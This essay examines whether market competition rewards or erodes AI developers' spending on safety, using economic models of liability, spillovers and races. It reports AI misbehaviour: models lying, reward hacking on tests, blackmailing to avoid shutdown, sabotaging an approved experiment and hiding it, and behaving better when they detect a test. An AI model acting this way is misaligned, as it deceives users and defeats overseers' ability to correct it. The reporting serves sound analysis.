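# Do Market Incentives Reward or Erode AI Developers' Investment in Safety?

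## What safety investment is and who benefits from it

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that an AI developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to lower the risk of harm from its systems. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and capital, and to move faster than one another. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) describes the safeguards in these companies' models as something each firm decides for itself.

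Whether such a firm spends enough on safety depends on how much of the benefit it receives. On one view, a careful developer gains customers, a better reputation and lower legal liability. Others argue that much of the benefit goes to outsiders and rivals who pay nothing for it, so competition leaves safety underfunded. Economists have long studied the same question for cars, drugs and power tools, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

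### What the money buys

The most visible safety investment is testing before release. Developers measure whether a new model can do dangerous things, such as helping with a cyberattack, and they have people attack it to find the requests that make it misbehave. They also pay for safeguards, such as extra training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Security spending protects systems from theft and tampering. Alignment research aims to get AI systems to act as their developers intend, including systems whose work people can no longer easily check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of AI scientists, divides safety research along similar lines: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after deployment.

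Delaying a release requires no spending, but it can cost a developer more than all its other safety measures if a rival makes the sales in the meantime. Gertz and Kilcrease cite the example of Anthropic, which announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws and withheld the model from public release.

Safety can also reduce a product's performance or a company's revenue, and these losses are just as hard to find in the accounts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an OpenAI paper, gives the examples of a maker capping the speed of a self-driving car and a company refusing to build a lucrative facial recognition system. Some spending counts as safety only in part. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that reinforcement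 learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Any figure for what a developer spends on safety therefore depends a good deal on how such items are counted.

### Buyers, bystanders and rivals

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency that puts an AI chatbot on its booking page. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about cancelling a trip, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay the model's provider for more safety training. Safety in this case is a private good, meaning that its benefits go to whoever pays for it, so a market can supply it. Reliability is mostly a private good.

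Other harms are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without their consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Askell and colleagues mention the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, where bias is more likely to hurt the defendant than the authority that bought the tool. A developer that prevents such harm cannot charge for the benefit it provides.

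A single safeguard can protect both a developer's customers and people who don't use its product. Gertz and Kilcrease expect consumers to worry about breaches that expose their own data, but to worry less about whether the product they use adds to cyber risk across society. A developer that hardens its model against attackers can therefore charge customers for protecting their data, but very little for protecting everyone else.

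One developer's safety research also benefits rivals that did not pay for it, an effect called a spillover. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and any competitor could read all of them. A published safety method is a public good because many developers can use it at once and its inventor cannot exclude those who did not pay, so markets supply too little of it. The industry's reputation is also a public good. A bad accident at one company can bring burdensome regulation on all of them, so a developer that prevents one protects its competitors at its own expense.

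*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, treats the safety of AI systems in general as a public good, with developers free-riding on one another's safety-enhancing data. That seems too broad, since the travel agency's better chatbot benefits the agency and its customers, and the agency pays for it. The claim is much stronger for data and methods that anyone can copy. A developer can keep those secret, and Delaney and colleagues think commercial concerns are one reason some safety research stays unpublished. Secrecy protects the developer's return, but it leaves other firms' customers without the safety benefits.

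The market is most likely to undersupply exploratory research, such as work on AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees, because it is expensive up front, it may fail, and everyone learns from it if it succeeds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument but concedes that nobody yet knows how much of the research that safety requires will be exploratory.

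The mix of published research loosely fits the view that companies favor safety work that improves their products. Of the 80 papers, 39% dealt with better use of human feedback, which also makes products more helpful. One paper dealt with building small misbehaving models to study them, and none dealt with the risks of several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to become much more interested in either topic. Yet 24% of the papers dealt with interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's inner workings, which has a less obvious benefit to customers. The count also ends in mid-2024 and covers publications, which may be a poor guide to spending.

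Even when safety benefits the buyer, the buyer may not notice. Safety is often a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. If a company runs a model for a year without trouble, the reason may be a careful developer or luck. Developers publish model cards, which are documents describing new models, but Gertz and Kilcrease argue that a business choosing between AI products can hardly use them to weigh the risks of its own deployment. The business may buy something riskier than it wanted, or buy nothing, and in either case the careful developer is not paid for its care.

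### When firms choose the right level unprompted

A standard result in product-safety economics is that firms choose the socially best level of safety when there is full information and the seller pays for all harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, illustrate this with a chainsaw. A safety guard costs $25 and saves the user $100 in accident losses. A buyer who knows this will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the manufacturer includes it without a court or inspector requiring it.

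Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, set out the general argument. Let *x* be the care a firm takes, *c(x)* the cost of producing one unit with that care, and *h(x)* the expected harm per unit, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. More care raises *c* and lowers *h*. If the firm is not liable for harm, informed buyers subtract *h(x)* from the price they will accept. If it is fully liable, buyers accept the full price and the firm pays *h(x)* in compensation. Leaving legal costs aside, the firm loses *h(x)* per unit either way, so it earns most by choosing the *x* that minimises *c(x)* + *h(x)*. As long as the product harms no one but its buyers, that sum is also the cost to society. A monopolist and a firm with many competitors sell different quantities but choose the same level of care. Daughety and Reinganum rank no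 liability above liability in this idealised world because lawsuits only add legal fees.

The assumptions are that buyers can see the firm's care before they buy, and that the firm knows no more about the risk than they do and learns nothing in private between the sale and the harm. The cost of care must also rise in proportion to output, and harm must fall only on customers. A frontier developer fits none of these assumptions well. It runs tests that its customers never see, it keeps learning about a model after release, and it pays for much of the safety training once, however many people use the model. Askell and colleagues add that the developer may itself be wrong about the risk, because neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident firm may spend too little on preventing even harm it would have to pay for.

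Where the ideal fails, something has to make the seller bear the cost of the harm. Firms have three incentives for safety: the market, because customers may leave or pay less; liability, because courts can make firms compensate victims; and regulation, which sets rules and penalties. Polinsky and Shavell stress that market forces do not penalise a firm for harming people who aren't its customers, such as fishermen whose waters are ruined by an oil spill, because they have no purchases to withhold. These people depend on liability and regulation for protection, and liability is limited because a firm cannot pay out more than it has.

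### A worked example of a partly borne harm

Suppose that if a developer spends *s* million dollars on safety, the expected harm from its system is 100/(1 + *s*) million dollars. If it spends nothing, expected harm is $100 million. The first million spent cuts that to $50 million, the second cuts it to about $33 million, and each further million reduces it by less than the one before.

Take a firm that bears all of the harm, whether as lost sales, compensation or fines. Its total cost in millions is

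*C(s)* = *s* + 100/(1 + *s*).

The cost is lowest where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of harm, which is where the derivative equals zero:

1 − 100/(1 + *s*)² = 0, so (1 + *s*)² = 100 and *s* = 9.

The second derivative, 200/(1 + *s*)³, is positive, so this is a minimum. The firm spends 9 million and leaves 10 million of expected harm. The total of 19 million is the lowest society can reach.

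If the firm bears only a quarter of the harm and strangers bear the rest, it minimises *s* + 25/(1 + *s*), which gives (1 + *s*)² = 25 and *s* = 4. It spends 4 million and leaves 20 million of expected harm. Spending a fifth million would cut expected harm by 3.3 million, a net gain for society, but would save the firm only 0.8 million. Stopping at 4 million instead of 9 million saves the firm 5 million in spending and raises expected harm by 10 million.

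For any borne share *a* between 1/100 and 1, the same steps give spending of 10√*a* − 1 and remaining harm of 10/√*a*.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Safety spending ($m) | Expected harm left ($m) | Total cost to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 1/25 | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 1/100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve has some support. Tsoy assumes that accident costs fall as a power law in the amount of safety training data, based on the scaling laws that machine-learning researchers have measured, and notes that economists of information security have used the same form for the risk of breaches. Tsoy applies the curve to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The underspending does not depend on this curve. Under standard assumptions about costs and returns, a producer that captures only a fraction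 of its product's social value invests less than would be best for society, a general proposition that *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies to tests of AI capability.

### Where the disagreement lies

The dispute is about how much of the harm from its products a developer bears and how competition affects safety spending. The developer's share must vary by type of harm. A chatbot that insults customers can cost its maker sales the same week, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of weaker incentives when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer could therefore spend about the right amount on politeness and far too little on preventing misuse, and its total safety budget would not show this. The share also depends on a firm's place in the supply chain. In Tsoy's model, the provider of the AI model suffers no reputational loss or liability when a business customer's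 chatbot goes wrong. The provider gains from safety only through the fee it negotiates with that customer, and it may underinvest because the fee returns only part of the value of safety.

The worked example contains no rivals, and in Daughety and Reinganum's idealised model rivals make no difference to care. They start to matter when safety is an upfront investment, like the clinical trials of a new drug or the safety training of an AI model. Competition lowers care by leaving each firm with fewer sales over which to recover the cost. It also raises care because a safer product takes customers from competitors, and this effect is stronger the more alike the products are. Daughety and Reinganum find that care can end up too low or, when three or more firms sell close substitutes, too high. Tsoy likewise finds that competing businesses which build on someone else's AI model generally invest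 more in safety than would maximise their industry's joint profit. In both models a firm benefits from taking care because customers see it or because the firm bears the cost of accidents. Neither model includes a race, in which the months a developer spends on safety let a rival release first, and the case that competition leaves safety underfunded depends heavily on that possibility.

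## The case that markets reward safety

On this view, customers already pay for most of what makes an AI system safe. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a digest of a December 2025 WIRED interview with Anthropic's president, quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" If she is right, developers recoup the time and money they put into safety through sales, and competition pushes them to invest more.

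### How safety could pay for itself

A model that ignores its instructions is a worse product. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives examples from the models of late 2024 and early 2025 in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code. A programmer who wants working software gains nothing from code that only passes the tests. Even a company with no interest in the wider risks of AI would want to fix these faults.

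The incentive should be stronger for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as email and a company's files. A business that gives an agent access to its payment system bears the loss if the agent misbehaves. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that nobody can yet use today's opaque models in "high-stakes financial or safety-critical settings", because developers cannot fully set limits on what the models do and a few mistakes could do great harm. A developer that solved this problem could sell to customers who now buy nothing. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large corporate customers.

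A good safety record may also help a developer hire and raise money. Skilled researchers are scarce and many of them worry about the risks of AI, so a careless company can lose them to a competitor. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that products had taken priority over safety. Investors worry that a scandal or lawsuit will reduce the value of their shares. However, *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bet that users, regulators and investors would care about a focus on safety, and concludes that "Safety lost the market".

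Anthropic's leaders also believe that one careful company can make its rivals more careful. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) reports Dario Amodei's argument that his company can start a "race to the top" by the way it competes. If a developer adopts a visible safety measure and still sells well, its rivals have to match the measure or explain to customers and regulators why they haven't. The main example is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for which safeguards it must have in place at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies.

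That sequence is weaker evidence than it looks because, as *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out, regulatory pressure on all the companies could explain why their frameworks resemble one another. Publishing a framework is also easier than delaying a product to comply with it. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences" for Anthropic. He values the episode for the culture it gave the company, but the market rewarded the developer that went first. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged in February 2026 that safety and commercial pressure still conflict.

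A race to the top should work best where outsiders can measure safety. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs a public tracker that compares models on 17 tests. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will set off such a race, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Permission to deploy, and safety as a business

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a company that wants to win the race to build human-level AI has to solve alignment first. He reasoned that society would not let anyone deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Politicians and the press had ignored covid until a few weeks before the lockdowns, and he expected a similarly sudden reaction to powerful AI. Developers would then need a solution so clear that experts agreed it worked, and a company without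 one might be unable to sell even the most capable system in the world.

In this argument, the incentive comes more from public alarm and the rules that follow it than from customers. Aschenbrenner conceded that the public reaction might be incompetent or achieve nothing. He also thought that developers were investing far too little in safety at the time, even for their own interests. His argument therefore gives a far-sighted company a good reason to spend more, but also evidence that companies had not acted on it.

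Others want safety to be a business of its own, with start-ups selling tools that monitor agents or block attacks while a customer's system is running. Supporters argue that a company learns quickly from its sales whether a tool is useful, whereas a charity can fund the wrong research for years. Companies can also raise far more money than charities, and a government can more easily require a safeguard that is already on sale. Cybersecurity grew into a large industry this way once breaches became expensive.

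These arguments are convincing for products that protect the buyer. A bank will pay to stop criminals from hijacking its agent. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive everyone, and a start-up that depends on the bank's money will tend to shift its work toward what the bank wants. Supporters of for-profit safety firms mostly accept this and want charities to keep funding the longer-term, more speculative research.

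### Rinehart's argument and the audit scores

Will Rinehart (2026) claims in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has already improved safety. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was responding to someone who feared that rival companies would skimp on testing. He argued that the pressure to release new models had created "powerful incentives to build better alignment tools". He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that a society learns what is safe by trying things and correcting its mistakes, and that each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, stopping because the next step might be dangerous also gives up the knowledge needed to manage the danger.

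Rinehart's evidence is that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. The scores come from automated audits, in which AI models test other AI models. He relies on a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and described in *Petri* (2025). To use it, a researcher writes a short scenario in plain English. In one, an AI financial adviser learns from a file that it will be told the next day to push all clients into high-risk investments. An "auditor" model plays the people and software in the scenario and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores the tested model on 36 dimensions, including deception of users and cooperation with misuse.

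In the first trial, Anthropic ran 14 models through 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, and both cooperated with misuse about half as much as earlier Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic called concerning. Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reported results from 181 scenarios. Recent models did better than their predecessors on most dimensions, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out because it took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. Rinehart accepts that xAI is "a different story altogether".

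Leike, who works at Anthropic, reports that its Claude models improved markedly from May to September 2025 and again by November, and that its researchers found that simple fixes worked. For example, they made some new training examples to stop models from acting against their users, such as by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Starting with Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such behavior in Anthropic's tests fell to almost zero.

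The scores have several weaknesses as a measure of safety. Anthropic warns that their absolute values mean little because they depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote, and it does not consider Petri a definitive benchmark. As a judge, GPT-5 seemed to grade OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. Anthropic also built the tool that ranks its own models near the top, although it averaged scores from several companies' models. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see the results as, in Anthropic's words, "neutral and credible".

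A harder problem is that models often recognize a test and behave better during it. Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri 2.0 more realistic, which cut by a median of 47% how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), describes a more direct check in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Leike guesses that test awareness explains only a small part of the progress, at least for Anthropic's models. That seems reasonable on this evidence, and the improvement over 2025 is probably real.

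Later results are more mixed. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as its most aligned model so far on its own automated audit. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to search for serious failures and found them in models from several developers. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Most of the other 11 models often interfered too, but they nearly always told the team. The researchers warn against ranking companies by these rates, because they were looking for failures and tuned the scenario on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results still show that a good average score can coexist with serious failures in particular situations.

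### Whether competition caused the improvement

Every frontier developer has competitors, so nobody can compare these companies with similar ones that face no competition. Rinehart shows that competition and better scores occurred together, but his essay offers little evidence that one caused the other.

Some of the improvement came from cooperation. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes how the two rivals agreed in early summer 2025 to test each other's public models for misaligned behavior and publish the findings in parallel. Petri is an awkward example of what markets produce, because Anthropic gave it away to anyone, including competitors, and built it on software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That looks more like a spillover than something a customer paid for, though the market could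 still have played a part, since a company might share a tool like this to improve its reputation.

The trend could also be explained by a fall in the cost of making models safer. If a few new training examples nearly eliminate a dangerous behavior, even a developer that bears only a small share of the harm will pay for them. Scores would then improve without any change in how strongly the market rewards safety, and they might stop improving once developers had made the inexpensive fixes.

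xAI is a problem for the argument because it competes for the same customers as everyone else. Gray Swan's tracker measured reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well on a task without really completing it. iAfrica gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, against 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The person hurt by this behavior is the customer, who receives work that only looks finished. If markets reliably rewarded even this kind of safety, two large companies would hardly be selling models that cheat in half the tests. Customers may not notice the cheating, or they may care more about price and speed. Given time, they may also punish it.

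### The part of safety that customers pay for

Markets may reward safety only where it also makes the product better. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues examined this overlap in the paper *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that results on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. A developer could therefore have reported progress on safety simply by building a more capable model.

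The models in that study are long out of date, and newer tests show large differences among advanced models from rival companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the nonprofit quickly found jailbreaks that worked across whole categories of dangerous requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidently, capability alone does not produce this protection, and some developers do a good deal of work to provide it.

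It is less clear that customers pay for that work, since it mostly protects outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI may do it to protect their reputations, because they fear lawsuits and regulation, or because their staff believe in it. Google and xAI, however, sold models without equally strong protection. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the public benefits less from the careful companies' spending than it would if all four had done the same.

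Customers can also want a model that follows unsafe instructions. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark of 100 everyday ethical dilemmas. In one, a sales manager demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a moral rule, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. According to the article, a market is emerging in which ethical stances are product features, with Claude as the conscientious model and Grok as the obedient one. Both can find buyers in such a market, so xAI would not need to become more like Anthropic to stay in business.

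Buyers reward what they can see, which may give developers the wrong incentive. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that today's models tend to pursue the appearance of success on a task. It attributes this mainly to poor training, not to a coherent hidden goal, and predicts that the problem will eventually be catastrophic if nobody solves it. This kind of quality is often a credence good, meaning that buyers can't verify it even after using the product, so the market gives developers little reason to correct the training.

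Even real progress on the visible problems might be too little. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also been better aligned, but judges the improvement too small for the higher stakes their capabilities create. For example, *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, quotes Anthropic calling the model the best-aligned it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It misbehaved less often than its predecessors but could do more damage when it did.

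Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Methods that depend on this will work less well once models act in ways that nobody can follow, a problem he calls unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by another Anthropic researcher, likewise considers most current models fairly well aligned. Rinehart himself says the trend is not guaranteed to survive the next large jump in capability. His optimism is compatible with their caution because he is describing problems that developers can already measure. Customers have little reason to pay for solutions to other problems before those problems appear.

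How much this matters depends on how much extra effort would reduce risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He believes that international coordination and significant investment could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. If he is right, commercial incentives could produce a level of safety far above zero and still leave a large risk that more spending would remove.

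### When outside effort replaces the developer's own

If markets reward safety, charities that pay for safety research may not increase the total amount of safety work, a problem people in the field debated in September 2026. Suppose a developer spends money on safety until another dollar there earns it no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a charity then pays for safety work that the developer would have bought anyway, the developer can cut its own safety budget and use the savings to compete harder, leaving the total amount of safety work at the level set by commercial incentives.

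The worked example of a partly borne harm shows how complete the replacement can be. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm spends $4 million and leaves $20 million of expected harm. Now let a charity supply $1 million of identical work. The firm minimises

*s* + 25/(2 + *s*),

which gives (2 + *s*)² = 25 and *s* = 3. The firm saves a million and expected harm remains at $20 million. The charity reduces harm only if it gives more than the $4 million that the firm would have spent. A gift of $6 million, for instance, drives the firm's own spending to zero and lowers expected harm to about $14 million.

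This result depends on the charity doing the same work as the firm. Suppose the charity instead discovers and publishes a method that makes every dollar of safety spending twice as effective. Expected harm becomes 100/(1 + 2*s*). The firm now spends about $3 million, less than before, yet expected harm falls to about $14 million. If other developers use the method too, the benefit is larger. So the argument is strong against paying for routine safety training at one company, but much weaker against funding research that everyone can use. It is also weak against funding work with no commercial value to a developer, such as research on problems that only future systems will have, or campaigns for regulation. Even routine work may be done better by people who care about the risks than by those who would otherwise have done it.

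The level of safety that incentives support can also change. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Such an incident makes customers, investors and governments more aware of the risks, which raises the commercial return on safety. Developers then spend more on safety and have fewer accidents, concern fades, and the incentive weakens. Because the incentive depends on the danger people can see, a developer that fixed visible faults but left hidden ones would reduce the pressure on itself without making its systems safe.

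## The case that competition leaves safety underfunded

Critics of the market's record on safety usually argue that some of the harm from AI systems falls on outsiders, that safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and that a developer that takes time to be careful may lose the market. These three arguments hold under different conditions and call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the race for market share and research spillovers as separate problems, and adds others, such as firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

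### Harm to outsiders, spillovers and speed

Harm to outsiders is a problem even without competition. The firm in the earlier worked example underspent although it had no rivals. A monopolist can also be too cautious, because customers gain more from a new product than they pay for it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when these two errors cancel. A monopolist releases an AI system at the socially best time only if

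harm the firm doesn't pay for / harm it pays for = customers' gain / the firm's profit.

Suppose a safe system would earn a monopolist $1 billion and give customers a further $3 billion in benefits, while an unsafe one would cost the monopolist $1 billion in liability. If the unsafe system would also cost everyone else $3 billion, the benefits and harms to others that the monopolist ignores cancel out. If it would cost them $30 billion, the monopolist has too little reason to wait.

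Competition can leave safety research underfunded because the developer that pays for it doesn't capture the benefits to other developers. Suppose a new safety method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of four developers $4 million in expected accident costs. The method would save $16 million in total, but no developer would fund it alone. A monopolist with all four firms' business would save the whole $16 million, so it would fund the research. Making developers fully liable wouldn't solve the problem, since the $4 million can already include all the harm the method would prevent from one developer's systems. Joint or public funding would solve it. The problem is also smaller when developers fear one another's accidents, because each then has a reason to give its safety methods away.

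When developers have rivals, customers and investors may favor whoever releases a powerful system first, so developers move money and time from safety to speed. Fortune (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who believes that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites similar comments from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said a joint pause would be very hard to enforce.

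Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, defined competitive pressure as a slope in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, meaning how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more in winning and its rivals' investment stays the same. The slope is flat when extra effort won't change the result, either because a lottery decides the winner or because the company is too far ahead or behind. It can be very steep when two companies are level. Two close rivals may therefore face more pressure than ten companies with one clear leader, which makes the number of companies a poor measure of competitive pressure.

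A race of this kind can reduce safety even when the danger falls only on the racers, because each will accept more risk to itself for a better chance of winning. Harm to outsiders makes the result worse.

### The 2016 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of the argument about speed.

1. There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
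2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

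The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, so 1/*µ* is the slope in Dafoe's definition. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The team therefore gains *εse*/*µ* from its better chance of winning. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

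*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

When *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, abandoning all precautions improves a team's score by as much as half the full range of capability. In a race between two teams, both choose complete safety, but in a race among five, each chooses *s* = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. All the danger in this model comes from the race, because a single team would have no rival to outrun and so no reason to take any risk.

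Information about capabilities usually increases the risk. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses safety *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If every team knows every capability, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. It benefits from doing so only if *s* − *Δ* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose safety of *Δ*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake, which means that the winner takes almost no precautions when the top two are almost level.

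Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the overall probability of disaster in each case. With *µ* = 2 they produce these values:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

It is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because no team learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. The ranking of the other two cases can change. When both enmity and *µ* are low, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' capabilities than to know only its own. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

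### Why firms may race at a loss

In the 2016 model, a team has no budget, and the only drawback of being careful is that it may fall behind in the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead assume that resources are limited. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the probability of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm.

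The first result is that dividing the same industry resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. A firm with many rivals is more likely to lose the prize if it waits, so it puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

A firm can also expect to gain from AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article by her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The authors think this helps explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each of them to race.

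A simplified model, with invented numbers and different equations from the paper's, gives the same pattern. Let *x* be the share of its resources that a firm puts into speed, and let *x* also be the probability of disaster if that firm finishes first. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 1. A firm that finishes first can therefore expect (1 − *x*) − *x* = 1 − 2*x*, and when a rival with share *y* finishes first, it can expect −*y*. If each firm has resources *R*, finishes at a rate of *Rx* per year and discounts the future at a rate *r*, the race is worth

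*V* = [*Rx*(1 − 2*x*) − *R* × (sum of rivals' *y*²)] / [*r* + *R* × (sum of all firms' shares)]

to the firm. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives the firm's best choice:

1 − 4*x* = *V*.

The more a firm expects from letting the race continue, the less it hurries to finish. At the critical number of firms, *V* is zero, so *x* is 1/4. When all *n* firms choose the same share *x*, *V* has the same sign as 1 − (*n* + 1)*x*. With *x* = 1/4, this expression is zero when *n* = 3, so the critical number is three firms.

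The table measures resources in units of *r*, the discount rate. If *r* is 5% a year, a firm that spent everything on speed would finish at a rate of 0.05 per year with one unit of resources and 0.5 per year with ten.

| Firms | Disaster risk, 1 unit each | Disaster risk, 10 units each | Value of the race to a firm, 10 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.15 |
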